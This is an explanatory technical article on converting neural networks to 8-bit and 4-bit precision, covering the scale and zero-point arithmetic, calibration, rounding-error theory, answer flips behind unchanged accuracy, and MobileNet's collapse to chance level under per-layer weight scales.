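# Running neural networks in reduced precision: expected accuracy loss and prediction collapse

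## How a network is moved from floating point to 8-bit integers

Quantization converts a neural network's numbers to a type with fewer bits. Researchers usually train networks in 32-bit or 16-bit floating point, and engineers often convert the trained network to 8-bit integers before deploying it on a phone, server or sensor. The conversion rounds almost every number in the network. Most networks lose at most one or two percentage points of accuracy, but some give nearly every input the same label while still running at full speed and without any error message. The arithmetic of the conversion largely explains how this can happen.

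### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns one label from a fixed list. The input enters as an array of numbers and passes through a sequence of layers. To compute each output, a layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its weights, adds up the products, and adds a constant called the bias. It then usually applies a simple function, most commonly the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers passed between layers, called activations, change with the input, so an engineer can only estimate how large they will get.

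The last layer produces one score for each label, called a logit, and the classifier returns the label with the highest. Only the order matters. Suppose the logits are 7.1 for "cat" and 5.0 for "dog". Rounding errors of 0.2 in each leave the answer alone. With 7.1 and 7.0 the same errors can reverse it. The gap between the top two labels is the margin, here 2.1 logits in one case and 0.1 in the other. (A function named softmax can turn logits into probabilities without changing their order, so some authors measure the margin in probabilities instead.)

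### Why deployers want smaller types

Running a network consists mostly of fetching numbers from memory, multiplying them and adding the products. These steps use most of the energy, according to *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad and colleagues, 2021). Going from 32 bits to 8 divides the memory by four, so ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with 25.6 million parameters, shrinks from about 102 megabytes to about 26. It also divides the computation needed for a matrix multiplication by about sixteen, because that computation grows with the square of the number of bits. An 8-bit multiply-and-add uses roughly a twentieth of the energy of the 32-bit floating-point version, according to figures collected in *Quantized Neural Networks for Microcontrollers* (Abushahla, Varam and colleagues, 2025).

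How much faster the network runs depends on the processor. On NVIDIA's Turing graphics chips, 8-bit tensor operations can run up to 16 times as fast as 32-bit ones, as Wu, Judd and colleagues (2020) report in *Integer Quantization for Deep Learning Inference*. For ordinary processors, Krishnamoorthi (2018) gives a typical speed-up of two to three times in *Quantizing deep convolutional networks for efficient inference*. Old hardware may even run the network more slowly, since it lacks fast 8-bit instructions and the conversions take time. On microcontrollers, the chips inside wearables and sensors, there is often little choice but to use integers. They frequently have less than a megabyte of memory, and Novac, Boukli Hacene and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantization and Deployment of Deep Neural Networks on Microcontrollers* that a chip without a floating-point unit has to emulate every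 floating-point operation in software.

### The number types

A floating-point number works like scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, a group of bits called the significand holds the digits, and another group called the exponent holds the power of two that sets the scale. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, so the rounding error stays about the same fraction of the value.

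FP32 has far more range than a network normally needs. Of the two common 16-bit types, FP16 has 5 exponent bits and 10 mantissa bits, and any value that rounds to more than 65,504 becomes infinite. BF16 keeps the range of FP32 by using the same 8 exponent bits, but has only 7 mantissa bits. Siegert (2026), *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models*, works with air pressure at sea level, which is about 100,000 pascals. That value overflows FP16, and BF16 can record it only in steps of 512 pascals.

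| Type | Size | Exponent and significand bits | Largest value | Largest rounding error | 0.3 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 4 bytes | 8 and 23 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.000006% of the value | 0.30000001 |
| BF16 | 2 bytes | 8 and 7 | about 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 0.4% of the value | 0.3008 |
| FP16 | 2 bytes | 5 and 10 | 65,504 | 0.05% of the value | 0.30005 |
| INT8 | 1 byte | none | 127 steps | half a step | depends on the step |

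INT8 has no exponent. It represents 256 evenly spaced whole numbers, from −128 to 127, or from 0 to 255 in the unsigned variant. To represent 0.3, an 8-bit integer needs a second number that gives the step size. Most problems with INT8 start with the choice of step size. The 16-bit types don't require this choice, but FP16 does require a check that the values fit within its range.

### Scale, zero point and clipping

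The companion number is the scale, *s*. A second number, the zero point *z*, is the integer that stands for 0.0. To quantize a value *x*, software computes

q = clip(round(x / s) + z, −128, 127)

where "round" picks the nearest whole number and "clip" replaces anything outside the two limits by the nearer limit. To get an approximate value back, it computes

x ≈ s × (q − z)

Jacob, Kligys and colleagues (2017) used this mapping in *Quantization and Training of Neural Networks for Efficient Integer-Arithmetic-Only Inference*, and Google adopted it in TensorFlow Lite, its software for running networks on phones and small devices. Google's *LiteRT 8-bit quantization specification*, for the successor to TensorFlow Lite, gives the same mapping. So does *Quantize ONNX Models*, the guide for ONNX Runtime, a widely used engine for models in the open ONNX format.

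In the simplest scheme, called symmetric, the zero point is 0, the integers run from −127 to 127, and the scale is the largest absolute value among the weights divided by 127. For weights that range from −1 to 1, the scale is 1/127, or about 0.0079. The weight 0.3 divided by this scale is 38.1, which rounds to 38, and converting back gives 38/127, or about 0.2992. Rounding changes each weight by at most half the scale, about 0.004.

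Adding a single weight of 50 raises the scale to 50/127, or 0.394. The 50 converts back exactly, but 0.3 is now 0.76 of a step, so it rounds to 1 and converts back to 0.394. The weight 0.1 rounds to 0, as does every other weight with magnitude below about 0.197. All the values between −1 and 1 now share the seven integers from −3 to 3, where before they had 255.

An engineer could instead leave the scale at 1/127 and let the 50 clip to 1. The small weights would keep their precision, but the largest would lose 98% of its size. Nagel and colleagues describe this as a trade between rounding error, which grows with the scale, and clipping error, which shrinks as the scale grows. A compromise usually exists for mild outliers, but there may be no good setting when one value is fifty times larger than its neighbours.

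The zero point helps with data that is not centered on zero. ReLU outputs are never negative, so a signed symmetric scheme wastes half its integers on them. For activations between −1 and 3, an asymmetric scheme spreads all 256 integers over the range, with a scale of 4/255 and a zero point of −64. The value 0.0 then becomes −64 and converts back to exactly 0. This matters because ReLU produces many zeros and image layers pad the borders of their arrays with them, so a small error in representing zero would recur in all those places. Converters, the programs that turn a trained model into a form that a particular runtime can execute, therefore stretch the range to include zero. Krishnamoorthi gives the example of values between 2.1 and 3.5, for which the range becomes 0 to 3.5. The steps are then 2.5 times as large as the data alone would require.

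### One layer in integers

Suppose one output of a layer is 0.3 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.1, where 0.3 and −0.6 are weights, 0.8 and 0.2 are activations, and 0.1 is the bias. The exact answer is 0.22.

With a weight scale of 1/127, the weights become 38 and −76. With an activation scale of 0.01 and a zero point of 0, the activations become 80 and 20. The kernel, the low-level routine that runs the operation on a given processor, multiplies 38 by 80 and −76 by 20. It adds the products, 3,040 and −1,520, to get 1,520. One unit of this sum represents the product of the two scales, 1/12,700. The converter has stored the bias as 1,270 in the same units, so the total is 2,790, which represents 0.2197.

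The running sum needs more than 8 bits. A single product can reach 16,256, so in the worst case a 16-bit total can hold only two products, while a 32-bit total can hold more than 130,000. The bias also has 32 bits because, as Jacob and colleagues explain, the layer adds it to many outputs, so any error in it would push all of them in the same direction.

The next layer takes 8-bit inputs with their own scale, say 0.03. The kernel therefore multiplies the total by M, the product of the weight and activation scales divided by the output scale. Here M is about 0.00262, and 2,790 × M is 7.32, which rounds to 7 and represents 0.21. To avoid multiplying by a fraction, the kernel writes M as 0.672 × 2⁻⁸, multiplies by an integer that represents 0.672, and shifts the result right by eight bits. Finally, it clips the result to the 8-bit range. If the lower end of the output range is zero, this clipping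 also applies the ReLU.

In this example, rounding the weights and summing in 32 bits introduced almost no error, but converting the sum back to 8 bits changed the answer from 0.2197 to 0.21. Each later layer receives values with errors like this and adds its own. Novac and colleagues describe how the accumulated error at the output can make the classifier choose a different class.

A non-zero zero point makes the layer slightly more complicated. Each product is then (q_w − z_w) × (q_x − z_x), with *w* for weights and *x* for activations, and it expands to

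q_w q_x − z_x q_w − z_w q_x + z_w z_x

The second and fourth terms contain only constants, so the converter can compute them in advance and add them to the bias. The third depends on the input, so the kernel would have to compute it for every input, but setting the weights' zero point to 0 removes it. Google's specification therefore follows the common arrangement of symmetric weights with integers from −127 to 127, and activations with a zero point anywhere from −128 to 127.

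### Choosing the ranges

A converter can compute the range of the weights from their values. To estimate the range of the activations, an engineer runs sample inputs through the original network and records the values in each layer, a step called calibration. Krishnamoorthi reports that about 100 small batches are typically enough for the estimates to settle.

The simplest rule sets the range to the smallest and largest values seen. It clips nothing in the sample, but one extreme activation stretches the scale, just as the weight of 50 did. A percentile rule ignores the most extreme values, for instance the top 0.1%. Other rules search for the range that gives the smallest squared error or best preserves the distribution of the values. A rule that suits a middle layer may be wrong for the logits. With a thousand labels, most logits are small, and a squared-error rule may represent them more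 finely by losing accuracy on the few large ones that decide the answer. For that layer, Nagel and colleagues recommend a measure that compares the resulting label probabilities.

Static quantization fixes the activation ranges at this point and uses them for every later input. It is fast, but the ranges depend on the calibration sample. If no calibration image produced an activation above 6 and a later image produces 9, the kernel clips the 9 to 6. Dynamic quantization recomputes the activation ranges for each input, which is slower but usually more accurate. Both methods keep the weights' ranges fixed. ONNX Runtime recommends dynamic quantization for transformers, the design behind today's language models, and static quantization for convolutional networks, the older design common in image recognition. A third option stores only the weights in 8 bits and computes in floating point. This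 saves storage and needs no calibration, but it gives up the faster integer arithmetic.

Per-tensor quantization uses one scale for a layer's whole weight array. This can work poorly for a convolutional layer, because its filters, each of which produces one output channel, can have weights of very different magnitudes. If one filter has weights up to 50 and another has weights up to 1, the shared scale is 50/127, or about 0.394, and the second filter's weights all round to integers between −3 and 3. Per-channel quantization gives each filter its own scale, so the second filter gets a scale of 1/127 and can use the full integer range.

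Weights can have per-channel scales with little extra computation, because each output sum involves only one filter and the kernel can multiply the finished sum by that filter's scale. Per-channel scales are harder to use for activations, because each output sums products from all the input channels, and the kernel would have to rescale those products before adding them. Converters therefore generally use per-channel or per-tensor scales for weights and a single scale for each activation array. Not every chip supports per-channel weight scales.

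### Converting after training, or training for the conversion

The method described so far is post-training quantization, which calibrates a trained FP32 network and then converts it to 8-bit integers. It needs a small sample of unlabeled inputs but no retraining.

Quantization-aware training simulates the integer version of the network during training. The training program quantizes each weight and activation and immediately converts it back to floating point, so the network's predictions already include the effects of rounding and clipping. The weights are stored in FP32 because a training step often changes a weight by much less than one integer step, and these small changes must accumulate. Training adjusts each weight according to how a slight change in it would affect the error, but a slight change usually leaves the rounded weight the same. For this calculation only, the program therefore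 usually treats values inside the clipping range as if they were not rounded. Training then tends towards weights for which small shifts do little harm. The method needs labelled data, the original training set-up and more computing time, so engineers usually start from a finished FP32 network and train it a little further.

The same quantize-and-return steps let engineers test a conversion on ordinary hardware, without the target chip. The simulation approximates the integer kernels, so its results can differ from the chip's.

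### Flips, collapse and chance level

Accuracy, the share of test inputs that a classifier labels correctly, is the usual measure of the damage from conversion. It can miss many flips, which are inputs to which the converted model gives a different answer from the original. If conversion changes the answers for 30 of 1,000 test images from right to wrong and for another 30 from wrong to right, accuracy stays the same even though at least 60 answers have changed.

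Prediction collapse is the extreme case, in which the model gives one or a few labels for nearly all inputs. The coarse scale from the earlier example can cause this. With steps of 0.394, logits of 0.25 and 0.35 both round to 0.394. If the top logits tie like this for every input, the software's tie-breaking rule picks the label regardless of the photograph. Faulty kernels and overflowing values can also cause collapse.

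Chance level is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 0.1% with 1,000 equally common labels and 10% with ten. A model that always gives the same label scores exactly chance level on such a test set, because it is right only on images with that label. A model that answers at random scores about the same, so a chance-level score alone is not enough to identify a collapse. If one label covers 90% of the test set, a model that has collapsed onto it scores 90%. The cases below range from ordinary accuracy losses, to conversions that keep the score but change many answers, to complete collapse.

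## The ordinary case: small losses in ResNet-50 and in today's language models

ResNet-50 typically loses about a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy when converted to INT8, and many language models lose between zero and two points at 4 bits. A simple theory of rounding predicts small losses when the quantization ranges suit the network's values. It also predicts that some answers will change even if the overall score does not, and it identifies the inputs whose answers are most likely to change.

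### How large the rounding error is

If the values spread over many steps, every rounding error between −s/2 and s/2 is about equally likely, where *s* is the scale. The variance of the error, its average square, is then

(1/s) × ∫ e² de, taken from −s/2 to s/2, = s²/12

The typical error is the square root of this, about 0.29 of a step. For the earlier weights between −1 and 1, with a step of 1/127, that is about 0.0023.

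One more bit doubles the number of integers, which halves the step and divides the variance of the rounding error by four. Engineers express the ratio of signal to error in decibels, as ten times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio between their average squares. A factor of four is 6.02 decibels, so each bit adds about six. If the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.25 and a largest value of 1, the ratio of average squares is about 12,000, or 41 decibels, at 8 bits. At 4 bits, with integers from −7 to 7, it is about 37, or 16 decibels.

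The formula assumes that no values are clipped. A clipped value can be wrong by far more than half a step, and clipping always moves large values inwards, so the errors do not average out. The formula also assumes that the error is unrelated to the value. That fails in the earlier example with a single weight of 50, where each small weight that rounded to 0 had an error equal to its own size.

When a layer adds up its weight errors, the size of the total error depends on whether they are independent. In a sum over 256 inputs, each equal to 1, with a typical weight error of 0.0023, independent errors centred on zero mostly cancel, and the sum is off by about 0.0023 × √256, or 0.04. If the errors all have the same sign, the sum is off by 0.0023 × 256, or about 0.6.

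Errors that lean one way occur in practice. *HiFA4* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 4-bit arithmetic inside attention, the part of a language model that computes a weighted average over the earlier words of a text. The attention weights should add up to 1. In the first layer of Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, rounding reduced the total in all 3.6 million blocks of the computation, by a median of 6.4%. Dividing by the total of the rounded weights removes this error. Together with an older correction for another non-zero average, it cut the number of changed answers on MMLU, a large set of four-option exam questions, from 2,283 to 1,476 out of about 14,000, without changing the size of the rounding step.

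A deep network adds error at every layer. If each layer passed on the earlier errors unchanged and added an equal share of its own, the error variance after 50 layers would be 50 times that of one layer, which lowers the signal-to-error ratio by 17 decibels. The 41 decibels of the 8-bit example would fall to 24, leaving errors about 6% as large as the signal. At 4 bits, the errors would be slightly larger than the signal. This estimate is crude because real layers amplify some errors and suppress others, and it ignores the rounding of activations, but it suggests why 8 bits are usually enough and why 4-bit methods need extra techniques.

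Some experimental evidence also supports treating rounding as random noise. In *One Model, Two Precisions*, Khan and T (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-0.6B to 4 bits and compared the result with copies whose weights had received random noise of the same average size as the rounding error. On 8,398 multiple-choice questions, the rounded copy disagreed with an 8-bit copy on 50.6% of answers. Three copies with noise spread evenly over each weight array disagreed with it on 52.1% on average. The match is loose, because the figure ranged from 45% to 68% across all five noisy copies, including two with the noise matched group by group.

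### When an error changes the label

If the top two logits differ by a margin *m*, and conversion adds an error e₁ to the first and e₂ to the second, the second overtakes the first only if e₂ − e₁ is larger than *m*. Lower-ranked labels would need an even larger difference in error to win. If no logit moves by more than 0.2, for example, every input with a margin above 0.4 keeps its label. Ordinary rounding therefore changes the answer mainly for inputs whose top two logits were close in the original model.

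If the error in the margin is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation σ, a prediction with margin m flips with probability Φ(−m/σ), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is 50% when the margin is zero, 16% at σ, 2.3% at 2σ and about 0.1% at 3σ.

*The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) tested this formula on reward models, which give each answer to a prompt a single score. Developers use them to choose the better of two answers, so the margin is the difference between the two answers' scores. The researchers converted models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights from BF16 to several 4-bit types and measured σ directly from the change in margins. In 30 combinations of model and method, 89% to 100% of flips had an original margin below 2σ. The formula overestimated the overall flip rate every time, typically by 20% to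 45%.

The same experiment helps explain why small models are more fragile. With NF4, a common 4-bit type, the smallest Qwen3 reward model had 24.9% of its decisions within 2σ of a tie and a flip rate of 6.8%. For the largest, the figures were 7.0% and 1.2%.

The formula worked less well for language models that read both answers and reply "A" or "B". It predicted that 23.6% of the decisions of Qwen2.5-3B would flip under one 4-bit method, and 37.6% did. Some flips had margins of 3σ to 5σ, where almost none would occur if the errors followed a bell curve. Conversion errors can also shrink margins systematically. Dong and colleagues found smaller logit margins after direct 4-bit conversion, even on questions that the original and converted models all answered correctly. For image classifiers, *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) found that the margin predicts flips only when the conversion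 preserves accuracy.

The flip rate can also be estimated from how much a model's probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word) change. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) examined 802 compressed or otherwise altered copies of 19 open models. It measured the change by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the original model's probabilities and the copy's. The share of positions where the most likely token changed was close to the total variation, with a median ratio of 1.05. A copy with an average total variation of 0.05 would therefore change about 5% of its top choices.

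### Measured losses in image networks

Krishnamoorthi measured accuracy on ImageNet, the standard set of photographs with 1,000 labels, after post-training quantization of weights and activations to 8 bits. These are the results for the larger networks, in percent:

| Network | Floating point | 8 bits, per-tensor weight scales | 8 bits, per-channel weight scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 v1 | 75.2 | 75.0 | 75.1 |
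| ResNet-50 v2 | 75.6 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| ResNet-152 v1 | 76.8 | 76.6 | 76.7 |
| ResNet-152 v2 | 77.8 | 76.1 | 76.0 |
| Inception-v3 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.0 |

The largest accuracy loss with per-channel scales is 1.8 points, for the second version of ResNet-152. All the figures come from simulated quantization, so they include rounding and clipping but not differences between chips. The same experiments include MobileNets that fall to chance level with per-tensor scales, which the next section discusses. These older image networks lost much more accuracy with 4-bit weights, between 2% and 10% even with quantization-aware training.

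Wu and colleagues tested a wider range of networks in 2020, covering 19 for image, speech and language tasks. They reported relative changes, so a fall from 80% to 76% counts as −5%. ResNet-50 went from 76.16% to 76.05%, a relative change of −0.14%. Fourteen of the 19 networks lost less than 1% or improved slightly. The changes ranged from −6.2% for EfficientNet-b0, a compact image classifier, to +1.1% for a translation network. Quantization-aware training brought EfficientNet-b0 back to 76.95%, just above its original 76.85%.

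These figures are the best results from six calibration rules for each network, and a default setting can do far worse. Inception v4's accuracy fell only from 79.71% to 79.63% when the activation ranges excluded the top 0.01% of values. When the ranges covered the largest value seen in calibration, its accuracy fell to 0.12%, about chance level.

### Language models at 8 and 4 bits

Converters for language models often reduce the precision of only the weights and leave the activations in 16 bits. Many also give each group of, say, 128 consecutive weights its own scale, so a large weight coarsens the steps only within its group. With a 16-bit scale and a 16-bit offset for each group, each 4-bit weight takes 4.25 bits of storage on average. Some methods, such as GPTQ and AWQ, use sample text to decide how to round or rescale the weights. NF4 spaces its values unevenly to suit weights with a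 bell-shaped distribution. Its step size varies, so the s²/12 formula does not apply directly.

A 2025 study by Kurtic and colleagues compared formats across the Llama 3.1 family. *The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026) reports that in this study FP8, an 8-bit floating-point type, was effectively lossless, INT8 lost little accuracy, and 4-bit weights did better than expected.

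*Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Priya and Wu, July 2026) compares FP32, FP16 and NF4 versions of five models with 3 to 14 billion weights on four reasoning tests of 500 questions each. It gives 3.1 points as the largest drop overall, but the largest in its table of FP32 and NF4 scores is 2.4 points, for the smallest model, which fell from 41.8% to 39.4% on a logic test. A score near 42% on 500 questions has a sampling error of roughly four points either way, so no single drop is very informative. But NF4 scored lower than FP32 in all 19 pairs in that table, by 0.6 to 2.4 points, which looks like a small real loss.

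Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, used a much larger test of 31,275 questions to study two models that choose one option from a fixed list, for instance to sort customer requests. With NVFP4, a 4-bit floating-point type for recent NVIDIA chips, the 9-billion-weight model lost 0.95 points against BF16 and the 27-billion-weight model lost 0.65. With a 4-bit format for llama.cpp, an engine many people use to run models on their own computers, they lost 0.36 and 0.02 points respectively.

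Very small models tolerate less rounding error. Khan and T used plain rounding with no calibration data. At 8 bits, accuracy went from 49.6% to 49.5% for Qwen3-0.6B and from 67.7% to 67.5% for Qwen3-1.7B, but at 4 bits Qwen3-0.6B fell to 36.8%. Reducing the precision of activations is also riskier than reducing that of weights alone. When Dong and colleagues converted the attention arithmetic of LLaMA 3.1-8B to 4 bits, the model lost 5.8 points without corrections and 2.8 with them on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text.

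### How a score can hold while answers change

The change in accuracy after conversion is

(newly right answers − newly wrong answers) / number of inputs

The score therefore stays the same whenever gains and losses are equal, as in the earlier example of 30 each. Answers that change from one wrong label to another do not affect the score.

Rababah and colleagues work out how much two models with equal accuracy can differ in which questions they get right. If both score 60%, they may be right on exactly the same questions, or they may both be right on only 20% of the questions, with each also right on a different 40%. In general, two models with accuracy *a* are both right on at least 2*a* − 1 of the inputs (or none, if that is negative) and at most *a*.

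Three recent comparisons at 4 bits fit the formula:

| Model and test | Inputs | Newly wrong | Newly right | All changed answers | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27-billion-weight decision model, 12 public tasks (Blagojevich and Sunderland) | 31,275 | 436 | 430 | about 1,000 (3.2%) | −0.02 points |
| Llama-3.2-1B reward model, choosing between two answers (Shewale and colleagues) | 2,985 | 60 | 59 | 119 (4.0%) | −0.03 points |
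| Mistral-7B with uncorrected 4-bit attention, MMLU (Dong and colleagues) | 14,042 | 696 | 642 | 1,957 (13.9%) | −0.38 points |

In the first row, about 135 answers changed from one wrong option to another, compared with 619 in the last row. The reward model has no such cases because each of its decisions has only two possible outcomes.

Eight-bit models show the same effect on a smaller scale. In Khan and T's test, the 8-bit copy of Qwen3-0.6B lost 0.1 points but changed 5.0% of its answers. The 8-bit image classifiers in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* that kept their accuracy changed 2.4% to 4.1% of theirs.

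Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues introduced flips as a measure for compressed language models in *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (July 2024). They tested Llama 2 and Yi chat models with several 8-bit and 4-bit methods. Across six methods and seven question-answering tests, accuracy stayed within about two points of the 16-bit original, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped. The only method with negligible flips stored weights in 8 bits and kept activations in 16 bits. Dutta and colleagues believed they were the first to identify flips, though they cited a 2021 proposal by Xu and colleagues to measure how faithfully a compressed model reproduces the original's labels.

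Their definition is narrower than the one used here because it leaves out changes from one wrong answer to another. Including those would raise their multiple-choice figures by roughly 20% to 40%, so flip rates from different papers are not directly comparable.

Newly right answers nearly balance newly wrong ones, even though a right answer can go wrong in several ways and a wrong one has to land on the single correct option. Dutta and colleagues' explanation is that wrong answers tend to have smaller margins, so they change more easily. On MMLU, the average margin of Llama 2 70B, measured in probabilities, was 0.758 for questions it answered correctly and 0.434 for those it got wrong. Converting the model to 4 bits changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones.

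Suppose a model with similar rates answers 500 of 1,000 questions correctly. It loses 25 right answers, and about 65 of its wrong answers change. Its score stays the same if 25 of those 65, or 38%, change to the correct option. Random choice among the three remaining options would give 33%, and Dutta and colleagues found rates above that. A model that starts at 90% would lose 45 right answers, and only about 13 of its wrong answers would change, so its score would fall.

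Near-perfect cancellation is therefore a special case. The reward models in Shewale and colleagues' study were 87% to 95% accurate before quantization, and newly wrong decisions outnumbered newly right ones in all 24 combinations of model and 4-bit method in the main comparison. The Llama-3.2-1B result in the table is the closest to a tie.

### How many flips come from something else

When a BF16 model is compared with its converted copy, the two often differ in more than number type. The copy may run in a different engine, in different batches or on a freshly started server, and each of these can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and so the rounding. Blagojevich and Sunderland measured these effects on 2,400 questions. With the model kept in BF16, switching engines, batch sizes or kernels flipped between 6 and 16 answers. Restarting the server with identical settings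 flipped none in llama.cpp and up to 22 in vLLM, an engine for serving language models. The highest counts in vLLM came from the NVFP4 version.

Within a single engine, 8-bit conversion flipped 21 to 51 answers (0.9% to 2.1%), and 4-bit conversion flipped 84 to 139 (3.5% to 5.8%). The 4-bit effect clearly exceeds the background variation between runs. However, the mildest 8-bit format flipped 21 answers in the smaller model, about the same as the 20 that flipped when the same NVFP4 server was restarted. An engineer who sees a 1% flip rate after an 8-bit conversion therefore cannot attribute it to the conversion without first comparing the original model with itself.

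### Changes in the kind of error

Conversion can also change the kinds of mistakes a model makes. Oladri and colleagues had a larger language model sort 30,000 worked answers into categories. Among the wrong answers of LLaMA 3.2-3B, the share that skipped a necessary step rose from 44% at FP32 to 78% at NF4. The share in which one early mistake spread through otherwise sound reasoning fell from 15.8% to 0.2%. When a second language model checked 600 answers, it agreed with 80.6% of the step-skipping labels but none of the early-mistake labels, so only the first result deserves much weight.

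The study also reports that the rate of correct answers with incomplete reasoning fell from 32.0% at FP32 to 19.2% at NF4 for the 3-billion-weight model, and from 29.9% to 13.6% for LLaMA 3.1-8B. For LLaMA 3.1-8B, nearly all of the fall had already happened at FP16, so 4-bit rounding cannot be the main cause. Oladri and colleagues attribute these shifts to small model size, but two 7-billion-weight models from other families showed no significant shift, so model family may explain the pattern equally well.

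*Beyond Accuracy* (Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which write a program, run it on test inputs and revise it. The study compared BF16 with 4-bit weights from AWQ and GPTQ on 115 competition problems, with three attempts at each. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B succeeded in 27 of 345 attempts in BF16 and 25 with AWQ. In BF16, 17 of the successes came without running any code, while all 25 AWQ successes followed at least one test run. The average number of test runs per problem was nearly the same, at 2.26 in BF16 and 2.29 with AWQ.

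Devstral, a 24-billion-weight coding model, solved slightly more problems after conversion, but it failed in different ways. With AWQ, crashes fell from 53 to 37 per round of 115 problems, while programs that ran but gave a wrong result rose from 45 to 51. The larger Qwen2.5-Coder-32B may have lost real accuracy. With AWQ it failed 16 attempts that the original had solved and solved 5 that the original had failed, a drop of 3.2 points. The drop is not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but the test is small and the 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.6 to 6.1 points. The agents' output was also partly random, so some of these differences would appear between two runs of the same model.

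### Which changes matter to a user

When a converted copy changes its answer, it often replaces one doubtful answer with another. The 8-bit Qwen3-0.6B answered only about half of Khan and T's questions correctly, and it was wrong on 65.8% of the third it was least certain about. A change from one wrong option to another matters even less to someone who only needs the right answer.

A reduced-precision model can make a different choice and still reach the same answer. Shewale and colleagues had reward models pick the best of 64 candidate solutions to each of 1,000 mathematics problems. After conversion to 4-bit precision, the reward models picked a different solution for 14.6% to 65.7% of the problems, depending on the model and method. The final answer changed for only 2.6% to 9.6%, because many candidates reached the same result. A user would therefore see a different explanation much more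 often than a different answer.

The same changes can do harm when someone is trying to fool the model. Shewale and colleagues also gave reward models one correct solution alongside three wrong but persuasive ones. In models with fewer than 8 billion weights, one 4-bit method changed 146 choices from right to wrong and 54 from wrong to right. With ordinary candidates and the 4-bit type NF4, the counts were 104 and 80, a difference that chance could explain. The harm also depended on the method, and NF4 reversed the pattern in a second family of models.

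Small changes can grow over a long answer. Dutta and colleagues used GPT-4 to score replies to MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations. Llama 2 70B scored 7.43 out of 10 in 16 bits and about 7.06 after an 8-bit conversion that had preserved its accuracy on most question-answering tests. In their examples, the 4-bit version did not follow an instruction to begin a story with a given sentence. Smaller models showed no consistent loss, and some converted versions scored higher than the original, which Dutta and colleagues attribute to noise in the judging. They describe flips as only a warning, since the difference will never show in some uses.

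Flips matter most to users who depend on the model's past behaviour. If a model decides whether an agent should take an action, a flip changes what happens, even if the two choices were close. A company that has tested or approved particular answers will need to recheck them. A system that catches crashing programs will miss more errors if the converted model more often produces programs that run but give the wrong result.

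Ordinary rounding mostly changes answers that were close to a tie. If many answers with wide margins change, that suggests another cause, such as a badly chosen scale, heavy clipping or a faulty kernel.

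## MobileNet: one scale per layer reduces accuracy to chance

MobileNets are small image classifiers that Google designed for phones. Krishnamoorthi converted two generations of MobileNet to 8 bits in the same 2018 experiments in which the ResNets lost less than two points of accuracy. With one scale for each layer's weights, both MobileNets fell to 0.1% accuracy on ImageNet, which is chance level. The table gives accuracy in percent.

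| Network | Floating point | Only activations in 8 bits | One weight scale per layer | One per channel, symmetric | One per channel, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet v1 | 70.9 | 70.8 | 0.1 | 59.1 | 70.3 |
| MobileNet v2 | 71.9 | 70.0 | 0.1 | 69.8 | 69.7 |
| MobileNet v2, wider | 74.9 | 74.2 | 0.4 | 74.0 | 74.0 |
| NASNet-Mobile | 74.0 | 74.0 | 72.2 | 72.1 | 74.0 |

Quantizing the weights caused nearly all of the accuracy loss, since both MobileNets kept at least 70% accuracy when only their activations were in 8 bits. Small size does not explain the collapse by itself, because NASNet-Mobile is not much larger than MobileNet v1 (5.3 million weights versus 4.25 million) and lost only 1.8 points.

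In 2017, Jacob and colleagues identified two common reasons why small networks lose accuracy when converted to lower precision. Weight ranges can differ more than a hundredfold between the channels of one layer, and a layer can contain single outlying weights. MobileNets have very unequal ranges because of how they compute convolutions and how converters handle the batch normalization step.

### Filters with nine weights

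In a standard convolution, each output channel is computed from all the input channels. With 32 input channels, 64 output channels and 3 × 3 filters, each output channel has 3 × 3 × 32 = 288 weights, and the layer has 288 × 64 = 18,432.

MobileNets split this work between two layers. A depthwise layer filters each of the 32 input channels separately, with nine weights per channel. A pointwise layer then mixes the 32 results into 64 output channels, with 32 weights per output channel. Together they have 288 + 2,048 = 2,336 weights, about an eighth as many as a standard convolution.

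The saving means that each depthwise output depends on only nine weights and that the layer processes each channel separately. Yun and Wong (2021), in *Do All MobileNets Quantize Poorly?*, suspect that this separation lets the channels' ranges drift apart during training. They divided each channel's weight range by the range of its whole layer and averaged the result over the channels. The average is 1 if every channel fills the layer's range, and about 0.035 if one of 32 channels spans 256 and the others span 1. In the networks they trained, this average dropped at the depthwise layers, where the layer's total range peaked.

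### Folding batch normalization into the weights

Batch normalization rescales each channel after a convolution. Training records the channel's mean μ and variance σ², and learns a new spread γ and a new mean β. The finished network then computes

y = γ × (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. This only multiplies the channel by one number and adds another, so a converter can "fold" it into the preceding convolution:

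new weights = old weights × γ / √(σ² + ε)

new bias = β − γμ / √(σ² + ε)

The floating-point network produces the same outputs as before, with one fewer step. But each channel's weights are now multiplied by a different factor, which is very large for a channel whose values hardly vary.

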